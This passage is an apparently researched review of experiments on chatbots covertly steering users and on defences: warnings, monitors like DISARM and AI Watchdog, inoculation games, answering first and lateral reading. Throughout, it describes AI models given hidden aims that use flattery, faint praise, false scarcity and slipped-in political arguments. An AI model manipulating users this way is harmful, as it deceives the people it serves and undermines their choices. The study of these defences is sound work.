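| Werner and colleagues | Two books | The assistant tried to influence their choice | 61% |
| *Ads that Talk Back* | Advertisements in everyday answers | They noticed products or brands | 67–88% |
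| Shi and colleagues | A manipulative reply next to a neutral one | The reply felt manipulative | 44–91%, depending on the scenario |

Steering is easier to spot with two products than with many. In the Murakami experiment, the assistant mentioned the book it favoured more than one and a half times as often as the other, and participants had several minutes to compare how it described them. Shoppers using a large catalogue see a handful of unfamiliar titles at a time and have little reason to compare how favourably the chatbot describes each one.

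Werner and colleagues also gave people strong hints. Before the conversation, they told participants that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books more than others. The researchers later asked about influence "towards a particular book", and correct answers could earn a £2 bonus. A participant who had noticed nothing but remembered the instructions therefore had good reason to say yes. Salvi and colleagues asked a vaguer question and gave no hints except in the labelled chat, where the share reporting bias rose to 39.9%.

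The steering ranged from blatant, such as a price list in an answer about light bulbs, to barely visible, such as a caveat about one of five books. In the book experiment, telling the chatbot to hide its aim reduced the share of people who reported bias by about a third.

Unless a study also measures how people react to honest replies, a high recognition rate can reflect general suspicion rather than an ability to tell manipulative replies from honest ones. Participants in the interviews by Shi and colleagues also saw a neutral reply, but the published rates only measure how often they identified the manipulative one, so someone who objected to both would have counted as a success.

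The concealed chat is closest to ordinary use, where people have many options, no warning and no second answer for comparison. Even the 14.6% may be too high for everyday use, because it comes from people who had just read a question about bias, and users are rarely asked such a question after buying something on a chatbot's advice.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Shoppers ask for recommendations, but a company that wanted to influence politics might have to bring up the subject itself. Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, clumsily raised a political subject in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

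Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a much subtler approach. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version that covertly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The rest used an ordinary version, and 632 of those ended the study with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

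The chatbot had a covert instruction to add a sentence or two about basic income when a conversation touched on a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. It could do this at most once per conversation. If an insertion at the end of a reply seemed forced, another model deleted it before the user saw it.

The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mention the policy. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to every version of the service, and by the end 60% of the group had seen a mention.

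| | Covert argument over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude towards the chatbot's side | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.128 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

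The covert effect on attitudes was barely statistically significant, and only on the one-sided test the researchers had planned. The one-point change in support for the monthly payment could easily be due to chance.

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to feel that their chatbot was trying to persuade them and that it was biased. The difference of 0.128 standard deviations is equivalent to a d' of about 0.13 if both groups' ratings have the same spread, which is almost the same as for the concealed chat in the book experiment. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the covert group would give the higher rating about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. The equivalent figure for the open conversation is about 86%.

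Velez and colleagues say that participants noticed even their restrained approach. This is true on average, but it doesn't mean that many individuals could have said what the chatbot was doing. The questions were about the service in general and didn't mention basic income. People who never saw a mention of basic income also lower the average. If they noticed nothing, the difference among the remaining 60% would be about 0.2 standard deviations.

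The covert group also became slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, although they trusted it as much as the others did and had used it about as often. A company that steers its users could therefore lose some of them, even if most cannot say what put them off.

### Weak steering or a restrained test

Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots may be much less able to persuade people covertly than many fear. They chose a policy that few Americans have firm views on and that is relevant to many everyday conversations. They expect an even smaller effect on a more divisive issue. Conversations about abortion, for example, made up only 0.04% of those on their service.

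Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the result either. The effect was 0.068 standard deviations after adjusting for how many people had received an argument for the assigned side, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later received more than twice as many persuasive messages as people whose conversations offered the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger.

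If a company told its chatbot to argue harder or more often, more people would notice. Perceived persuasion increased by roughly four times as much as attitudes changed, for both the covert and the open approach, which fits this prediction. The covert effect on attitudes is too uncertain for the similar ratios to mean much, but hiding the aim doesn't seem to have given the chatbot much more influence for the same amount of suspicion.

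The test was also arguably too gentle to settle the matter. The passages naming basic income had a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, but a determined company could also train the model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources. It could also favour one political side across many subjects, though outside auditors would then have more chances to catch it.

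The comparison favoured the open conversation because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, whereas the last covert argument might have come weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or 0.14 after adjusting for exposure. These people were not a random group, but the higher figures suggest that some of the influence had faded in the others. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

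Their pilot study may be the best evidence that covert steering can shift opinion more. During the earlier four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. With some participants, the chatbot secretly argued that social media is good for mental health and left out the harms unless the user raised them. With others, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, five times the effect of the covert argument about basic income. About 0.10 remained after three weeks and almost nothing after nine.

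Velez and colleagues consider the pilot closer to open persuasion, because they told participants what to discuss. But the chatbot's aim was still secret. The main experiment is therefore good evidence that passing remarks on a subject the user didn't raise have little effect, but much weaker evidence about slanted answers to questions people ask. In the book experiment, every participant wanted a recommendation, so the chatbot always had a chance to steer them.

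## Whether warnings and training help

In most of the steering experiments, people learned what the chatbot was doing only afterwards, if at all. They could learn this sooner from a warning, and training could teach them what to look for. Both approaches assume that people who recognise manipulation will resist it. Researchers first examined this assumption in advertising.

### What recognising a tactic changes

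*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people use what they know about persuaders' goals and tactics to cope with attempts to persuade them. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes this knowledge as a kind of literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

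The model's central idea is that recognising a tactic changes what a message means. A customer who hears a shop assistant say "that coat really suits you" may take it as an honest opinion. After hearing the assistant say the same thing to the next three people, the customer sees the remark as a sales technique that gives no information about the coat. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a reader's summary, gives the example of Instagram influencers, whose posts looked like tips from a friend until followers learned about sponsorship.

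People who recognize a sales attempt often resist it, but under the model they don't have to. They also use the attempt to judge the product and the seller, and they may decide that the pitch is fair or that they want the product anyway. This fits the Murakami experiment, in which steering still worked on people who noticed it.

The model also suggests that a specific warning should work better than a general one. Knowing that a chatbot's praise for one hotel is a sales tactic changes what that praise means to the user, but knowing only that the chatbot may be biased doesn't change the meaning of any particular sentence.

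### Warnings before the message

Psychologists use the term "forewarning" for telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade them. Two meta-analyses in *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) found that warned people resisted persuasion more when the topic mattered to them or when the persuasive message actually followed the warning. They seem to have resisted by strengthening their own views, for example by thinking of reasons for them.

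On topics that mattered less, a warning had the opposite effect before the message arrived, moving people towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn's explanation is that warnings can threaten people's self-image as well as their attitudes. Someone with no strong view may prefer having agreed all along to being persuaded.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains, which found that forewarning and inoculation (training on weakened examples of manipulation) increased resistance by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. In experiments where people rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI, their ratings would move roughly 8 or 9 points less. This is a useful effect, but a randomly chosen warned person would be more resistant than a randomly chosen unwarned person only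 about 60% of the time.

Warnings can make people more resistant to accurate information as well as false information, so more resistance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. In a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones (cited in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*). DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about ChatGPT's politics similarly protected people's misconceptions from accurate corrections.

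People also need to have a view before they can strengthen it. A person who asks a chatbot which pension to choose may have no earlier opinion to defend, so a warning can make them uneasy about the advice without giving them an alternative.

### When disclosure backfires

Telling people about an adviser's conflict of interest can leave them worse off. In a 2005 paper, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the researchers disclosed this, the advisers exaggerated more, and people didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once everyone knew about their incentive, or they may have expected people to discount what they said.

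Smith and colleagues also cite a 2013 paper in which Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can pressure people to follow advice they distrust. For example, turning down a doctor's recommendation after the doctor has admitted a financial interest can look like an accusation.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. People probably worry less about offending software. A chatbot also doesn't feel licensed to exaggerate, and in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot pushed sponsored books equally hard with and without "Sponsored" labels. But a shop that had to label its advertising could instruct its chatbot to push harder to make up for the labels. The remaining problem, that people don't discount the advice enough, doesn't depend on whether the adviser is a person or a chatbot.

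### Naming tactics during a conversation

Smith and colleagues built an interface called DISARM that names an AI's tactics and hidden aims during the conversation. They tested it on 488 Americans, who each asked an AI for advice on a topic they had said they were fairly unsure about.

The AI, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. It could choose from 17 tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority, but used no more than one per reply and backed off when the person resisted. The researchers had made it subtler after a pilot study, because the first version was so obvious that the disclosures added little.

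About half of the participants had an ordinary chat window. The rest used DISARM, which did nothing until the AI's third reply. It then showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, it tagged each manipulative reply. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic, how it might be influencing the reader and the hidden aim it served. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, counted the tactics so far.

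| | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the AI's hidden aim (out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Rise in confidence in one's own rating (out of 100) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust that the AI had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Advice seemed biased (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

People with DISARM moved 12 points less towards the AI's position (95% confidence interval 8 to 16), a reduction of 78%. The difference is half a standard deviation, slightly more than the older research on forewarning would predict. It is also notable because these people had chosen topics on which they had little conviction to defend. They still moved 3.3 points, which is probably not due to chance.

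Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their ratings, even though the AI had swayed the beliefs of people without disclosures and barely changed the beliefs of people with them. A user who feels more certain after talking to a chatbot therefore can't tell from that feeling whether the chatbot has swayed them.

### What people said back

The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from the people who used DISARM. In 40.5% of the messages, people carried on without resisting. In 28.4% they argued with the AI, for instance by saying its advice didn't suit their circumstances, and in 24.0% they tried to redirect it by asking for other options or declining a suggestion. Only 4.6% challenged the AI's motives, including one in which a person wrote that it felt "like you are steering me to only that option".

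The timing of the first notice partly explains people's passivity. Everyone sent three messages before it appeared. These early messages make up about 37% of the total, and people had little reason to resist when they wrote them. But even if every challenge to the AI's motives came after the notice, such challenges would make up only about 7% of the later messages.

People who resisted less moved further towards the AI's aim, but the correlation was modest (0.28) and may arise because easily persuaded people argue less. Challenging the AI's motives wasn't clearly associated with which way people moved. Smith and colleagues didn't classify the messages from the ordinary chats, so it is unclear whether the disclosures made people argue more. The disclosures may have worked mostly by changing how people read the replies, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict.

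### Reading the plan and reading the text

Before each reply, the AI wrote down the tactic and hidden aim it was going to use, and DISARM read that plan. A user's software probably wouldn't have this advantage, because a company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to publish its chatbot's plans.

Smith and colleagues first tried to label the replies from their text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.35 and 0.49. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. A language model did the same task, and its agreement with the two researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11, almost no better than chance. The team then gave up on this approach.

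Every AI in the experiment was manipulative, and every tag matched the AI's own plan, so participants could trust every tag without judging whether it was right. The experiment therefore tests only correct labels and doesn't show how labels would work in practice. If a less accurate labeller put the same tags on honest replies, people who trusted the tags would be steered away from good advice.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. An official-looking notice had told them that the chatbot could be manipulative, so admitting minutes later that it had changed their minds would have made them look foolish. That could account for some of the 12 points, though probably not all of them. DISARM may also have caused a wider suspicion of AI. After the researchers revealed the AI's real aim to everyone, people who had used DISARM showed a larger drop in their belief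 that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart.

### A watchdog that works from text

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that works from text alone. A cartoon dog beside the chat window barks when a separate language model detects a manipulative reply.

In the experiment, 150 Americans planned a week in Paris with a chatbot and then researched the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation. The chatbot, GPT-4o, gave each of them 28 replies, and the researchers had scripted 10 of these to contain one of five manipulative behaviours:

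- flattering the user
- favouring a brand
- claiming human memories or sensations
- slipping in a topic the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something harmful, such as sharing clients' names in the presentation

After each of these replies, the participant chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. Participants could also flag any reply they thought was manipulative. In one case, the chatbot called a hotel "a boutique gem" and gave a nearby alternative a single flat sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings.

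The researchers divided people into five groups of 30. Two groups read a briefing about the five behaviours beforehand, and one of these also practised writing a manipulative message. Two other groups received warnings from the barking dog, which named the suspected behaviour and asked a question to make them think. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

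| | Manipulative replies flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and practice | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across the experiment, 80% of people flagged none of the manipulative replies, and flagging rates did not differ statistically significantly between groups. But the share of steered suggestions that people followed was 18 percentage points lower with the dismissible warning than with no help. Half of the people with no help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dismissible warning.

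With 30 people per group, these figures are rough. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 18-point reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 28 points. Only the dismissible warning differed significantly from no help, but this doesn't show that it was the best of the four. The difference between it and the warning that required a reply could easily be chance, and both briefings came close to a significant effect. The choices also had no consequences, because nobody was going to stay in the hotel.

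### Resisting without recognising

People with the dismissible warning resisted manipulation more, although they did not recognise more of it. At the end, they rated how present manipulative patterns had been at an average of 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.51 in the group that had no help. This counts against the explanation that they noticed the manipulation but saw no need to flag it because the warning already had.

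This is odd, because the dog barked often. Going by the classifier's average errors, it barked at about 13 of the 28 replies, and it named a suspected behaviour each time. Perhaps people stopped reading the explanations and treated the bark as a cue to pause or pick the other option. Or they might have read the warnings and disagreed with them, yet still felt less sure of the suggestion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a quick warning can change behaviour without much deliberate thought, but they didn't measure attention or mental effort.

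A monitor like this does protect users, but someone who turned down the expensive hotel because a dog barked has probably learned little that would help in a conversation without the dog. They have also moved some of their trust from the chatbot to the dog. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out, a monitor that changes people's choices without their awareness is itself a form of persuasion, and a dishonest company could use one to steer people.

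Tools like these need to be judged on both flags and choices, because the dismissible warning improved people's choices without leading them to flag more. "Sponsored" labels have sometimes had roughly the opposite result, with more people noticing bias but not clearly changing what they chose.

The 53.7% covers only the steered suggestions. People with the dog may also have turned down more of the chatbot's honest suggestions, since the dog gave false alarms. In the group with the dismissible warning, it missed about 1.3 of the 10 scripted replies and barked at about 4.1 of the other 18. Its hit rate was about 87% and its false-alarm rate about 23%, giving a d' of about 1.9. If only 2% of a chatbot's replies were manipulative, as they might be in everyday use, about 7% of the barks would be correct, and people would probably soon learn to ignore the dog.

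Even this accuracy probably overstates how well the tool would detect subtler manipulation. To favour a brand, the chatbot was told to spend two or three warm sentences on one option and exactly one plain sentence on the other, and the classifier was told to look for that imbalance. The behaviours were clear enough for two human coders to agree fairly well on whether a reply contained one (a kappa of 0.78). In Smith and colleagues' study, the manipulator was subtler and there were many more tactics to tell apart, and both the coders and the classifier did much worse.

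### Practising on weakened examples

Inoculation trains people to detect manipulation themselves instead of relying on software. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. He proposed that showing people a weakened argument against something they believe, along with its refutation, would prepare them for a stronger one later. Modern versions teach people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of answering particular arguments, in the hope that they will spot those techniques on any subject.

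Neuroscience News describes three forms of this training. People can read a text that explains common tactics, watch a short video that exposes emotional manipulation, or play a game in which they produce fake news themselves. The best-known game is *Bad News*. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, explain that players try to gain followers and credibility on an imitation of Twitter by using six techniques:

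- discrediting opponents
- using emotional language
- setting groups against each other
- impersonating people through fake accounts
- spreading conspiracy theories
- trolling, or provoking outrage

Early results were encouraging. In *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), 196 people judged 18 fake headlines before and after playing either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. Those who played *Bad News* got better at spotting the manipulation techniques in the headlines and more confident in their judgements.

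However, many studies of inoculation didn't report how well people told misinformation from real information. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 people, found only 12 that did, compared with 31 that measured how credible people thought misinformation was. In 35 of the 42 studies, researchers measured the effect immediately after the training.

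### More discerning or more suspicious

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using signal detection theory. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games did not improve people's ability to tell them apart. Instead, players rated all news as less reliable. In Basol and colleagues' data, for example, discernment improved by 0.09 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the tendency to call headlines unreliable rose by 0.47.

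Higham and other researchers have also shown that including true headlines isn't enough if a study only compares average ratings. Suppose, with invented figures, that players accept 50% of false headlines and 98% of true ones before a game. The game then makes them stricter about everything, raising their threshold by half a standard deviation, so they accept 31% of the false headlines and 94% of the true ones. The gap grows from 48 percentage points to 63, which looks like better discernment, but d' stays at 2.05, so players are no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The gap grows because players accepted nearly all the true headlines to begin with, so the same shift lowers acceptance of those by only 4 points, compared with 19 for the false ones.

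This may have happened in the first study of *Bad News*, which had more than 14,000 players. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that the study's researchers had made up the false headlines, whereas the true ones had been widely reported.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports four replications that used more true tweets than the original experiment. In all four, playing the game lowered belief in false tweets, but it also lowered belief in true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount.

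Proponents of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They also used signal detection theory, reanalysing 33 experiments with 37,025 people. They found that both games and videos consistently helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general.

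### How far the findings conflict

Some of the conflict comes from differences in scope. The critics analysed two games, while the larger analysis included videos, which might work better. A study of 200 people could also fail to detect a small improvement that would be clear among 37,000. But Simchon and colleagues also found an improvement from games, with no increase in suspicion, which contradicts the critics.

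Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds the new analysis rigorous but notes that all 33 experiments come from the proponents' own research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, running more of them doesn't remove it. Stafford also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues that found more scepticism after inoculation but no improvement in discernment.

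Seabrooke and colleagues re-examined one of the best results for *Bad News*, an Indian study of 1,002 people in which discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study judged one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier. The new experiment gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the order of the sets for half of them. Discernment did not improve (0.04 standard deviations), and this time suspicion didn't clearly increase either. Each test had only two true headlines, so the measure is coarse, as it was in the original study.

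The share of true headlines in a test may also affect the results. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the game raised people's ratings of true headlines when half of those shown were true, but not when most were false. People who see mostly false headlines may reasonably become suspicious of all of them.

Adding feedback exercises to inoculation games looks more promising than using the games alone. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues did this in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. Seabrooke and colleagues give the figures for one experiment with 2,558 people. The game *Bad News* alone made players 0.35 standard deviations more suspicious but no more discerning. With the exercises, suspicion rose by only 0.16 and discernment improved by a tiny 0.06.

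On this evidence, inoculation can probably improve discernment a little, at least with well-designed material, but the games don't reliably do so. The disagreement won't be settled until independent groups find the same improvement with realistic headlines.

### Spotting manipulation and judging truth

Training may teach people to recognize manipulation without helping them judge what is true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies of inoculation against emotional manipulation, with 7,286 participants in total. The training made people better at identifying such manipulation but no better at telling true content from false, unless the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

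This makes sense, because emotional language can fill a true report of a massacre and be absent from a false claim about interest rates. The prompt probably helped by reminding people to ask whether the claim was true.

The gap is wider for deceptive AI explanations. The explanation that blamed vaccine production for the climate crisis attacked nobody and used no emotional language, fake accounts or trolling. It did support a conspiracy-minded conclusion, but in the tone of a textbook. A player who had mastered all six techniques in *Bad News* would have found little to object to. Training for chatbot users would have to cover other techniques, such as flattery, missing comparisons and faint praise for the alternatives.

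The 33 experiments were about judging news, not talking to an AI. The closest test in live conversations is the AI Watchdog experiment, which briefed two groups on the exact five manipulative behaviours the chatbot was about to use. One of the groups also practised by writing a manipulative message, as players of *Bad News* do. In both groups, the share of steered suggestions that people followed was about 12 percentage points lower than among people with no help, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Even after the briefing, people flagged only about one in ten manipulative replies.

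## Self-checking routines and outside checks

Most people will never take a course on manipulation or install a tool that warns them about it, but they can adopt a checking routine, such as answering a question themselves before reading the chatbot's answer. Some routines use only what the reader already knows, and others use evidence from outside the conversation.

### Answering before the AI does

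Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that users have to stop, or commit to their own answer, before they accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 Americans. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

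In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people either answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient. The middle row is approximate because it was calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
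|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly, but that share was still much lower than among people with no AI. When the AI was right, forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. On these figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

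However, forcing also helped people tell the AI's right advice from its wrong advice, as well as making them more suspicious. When the AI suggested a wrong ingredient, people accepted it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. If picking the right ingredient when the AI was right counts as accepting its advice, d' rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

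Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This held for the complete task, in which people also had to find the best replacement. But both groups improved by nearly the same amount at picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, from 8% to 29% for people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% for the others.

Later tests were less encouraging. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a supposed AI. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who gave a verdict before seeing that assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

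But the people who had judged first then saw the AI's assessment too, and only 43% of them were still right after confirming or changing their judgment. In the other group, 34% were right at the same step, and chance could explain the difference. Of the 150 participants, 25 adopted the AI's wrong verdict and 67 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, so the AI more often made people unsure of what the witnesses had plainly told them than convinced them of the wrong verdict.

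*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested the routine on a writing task. Writing their own response first did not protect people from the AI's invented content. They also relied on the AI more when they did not have to write first, perhaps to make up for the extra effort when they did. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no detectable benefit from forcing in their AI Watchdog trial. They cite a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to protect people from biased advice about mental health emergencies.

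Some of the evidence is positive. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. People who made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's, and could then revise it, were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's prediction first or not at all.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer takes a minute or less and leaves a record that shows whether the person's view later changed. It works only if the person treats a disagreement with the AI as a reason to check, instead of settling on an answer between the two. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the related criticism that cognitive forcing only delays the AI's recommendation and doesn't help people weigh the alternatives.

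### Considering the opposite

One way to weigh the alternatives is to imagine that the evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. In such experiments, people usually find the study that supports their view more convincing and end up with more extreme views.

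Telling students to be as fair and unbiased as possible made no difference, probably because people who are biased already think they are being fair. Other students had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students rated the two studies about equally, and their views did not become more extreme.

A similar exercise can reduce overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People's confidence became more realistic when they wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down a reason it might be right.

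Someone reading a chatbot's case for a hotel could ask what case it might have made for the hotel next door. If the chatbot warns that the other hotel is noisy, the reader could ask whether the recommended one is any quieter. This takes only a minute or two and addresses the faint praise and selective caveats that seem to have worked so well in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

But Lord and colleagues gave their students evidence on both sides. A reader with a one-sided explanation has to think of the opposing arguments without help, and failing to think of any may make a false claim seem safer to believe. An AI can supply arguments for both sides, but in the experiment by Si and colleagues this also made people less accurate when the AI had been right.

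### Looking for manipulative tactics

Readers could instead search the text for flattery, fear, false urgency and other warning signs. This routine assumes that the messages that use these tactics most are the ones that change people's minds, but two large studies from March 2026 are evidence against this.

For *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected 1,035 conversations in which people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some, the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging risky investments when someone asked whether to start investing. In others, it had a hidden aim meant to help the user, or no hidden aim. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

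The researchers then scored every conversation with automated methods from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the model had been, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in belief shift.

These were software detectors, so the result doesn't directly show how well people would do. A perfect detector could also fail this test, because honest advice may change beliefs just as much as manipulation does. Shen and colleagues similarly point out that spotting manipulative language and predicting its effect are different tasks. Still, a reader who finds no tactics in a conversation has learned almost nothing about whether it changed their mind.

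Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict people's final ratings from the transcripts. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in rating was 0.38 to 0.46. Part of that correlation is probably an artefact, because the models also saw each person's first rating. The researchers subtracted that rating from both the predicted and the actual final rating, so the two changes can correlate even if the model learned nothing from the conversation. Someone who starts at 95, for example, has much more room to move down than up.

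Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with tasks about public policy, investments and food supplements. Some participants talked to a model told to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. An automated judge checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the other.

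On public policy, using manipulative tactics more than three times as often made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions. In the other two domains, the model told to manipulate was more effective on some measures. For example, it strengthened more people's existing investment preferences and reversed more people's preferences between supplements.

Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. But fear was among the most common tactics, so a reader who watched for it would have been guarding against something that seldom worked. Someone who checked the replies of the model that was given only a hidden goal would have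 found no manipulative tactics in more than nine out of ten.

Being good at spotting fake news may not help people much against a manipulative chatbot. In the AI Watchdog trial, people who scored higher on a test of telling real news from fake flagged somewhat more of the manipulative replies, but they followed the suggestions the chatbot steered them toward about as often as everyone else.

### Leaving the page

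Professional fact-checkers spend little time studying a doubtful text. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US pediatricians, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

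All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable, but only half of the historians and a fifth of the students did. The historians and students tended to stay on the site and judge it by its appearance, tone and references. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. In a later study, Wineburg and colleagues gave high-school students six lessons in the method, and these students improved more than students in ordinary classes.

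Lateral reading takes a few minutes and is good at revealing a source's undisclosed interests. A user could look up who runs a shopping chatbot and whether sellers pay for recommendations, or what other experts think of a clinic that the chatbot cites. The method works less well on the chatbot itself, because looking into its owner doesn't reveal the chatbot's current instructions or an honest mistake in a particular answer.

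Searching for the claim is more direct, but it can backfire. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments in which people judged news stories, some of them after searching online. Searching made people more likely to believe false stories, mainly those people whose searches returned low-quality sources. Few reliable sites may have covered a false story, so a search may return mostly sites that repeat it.

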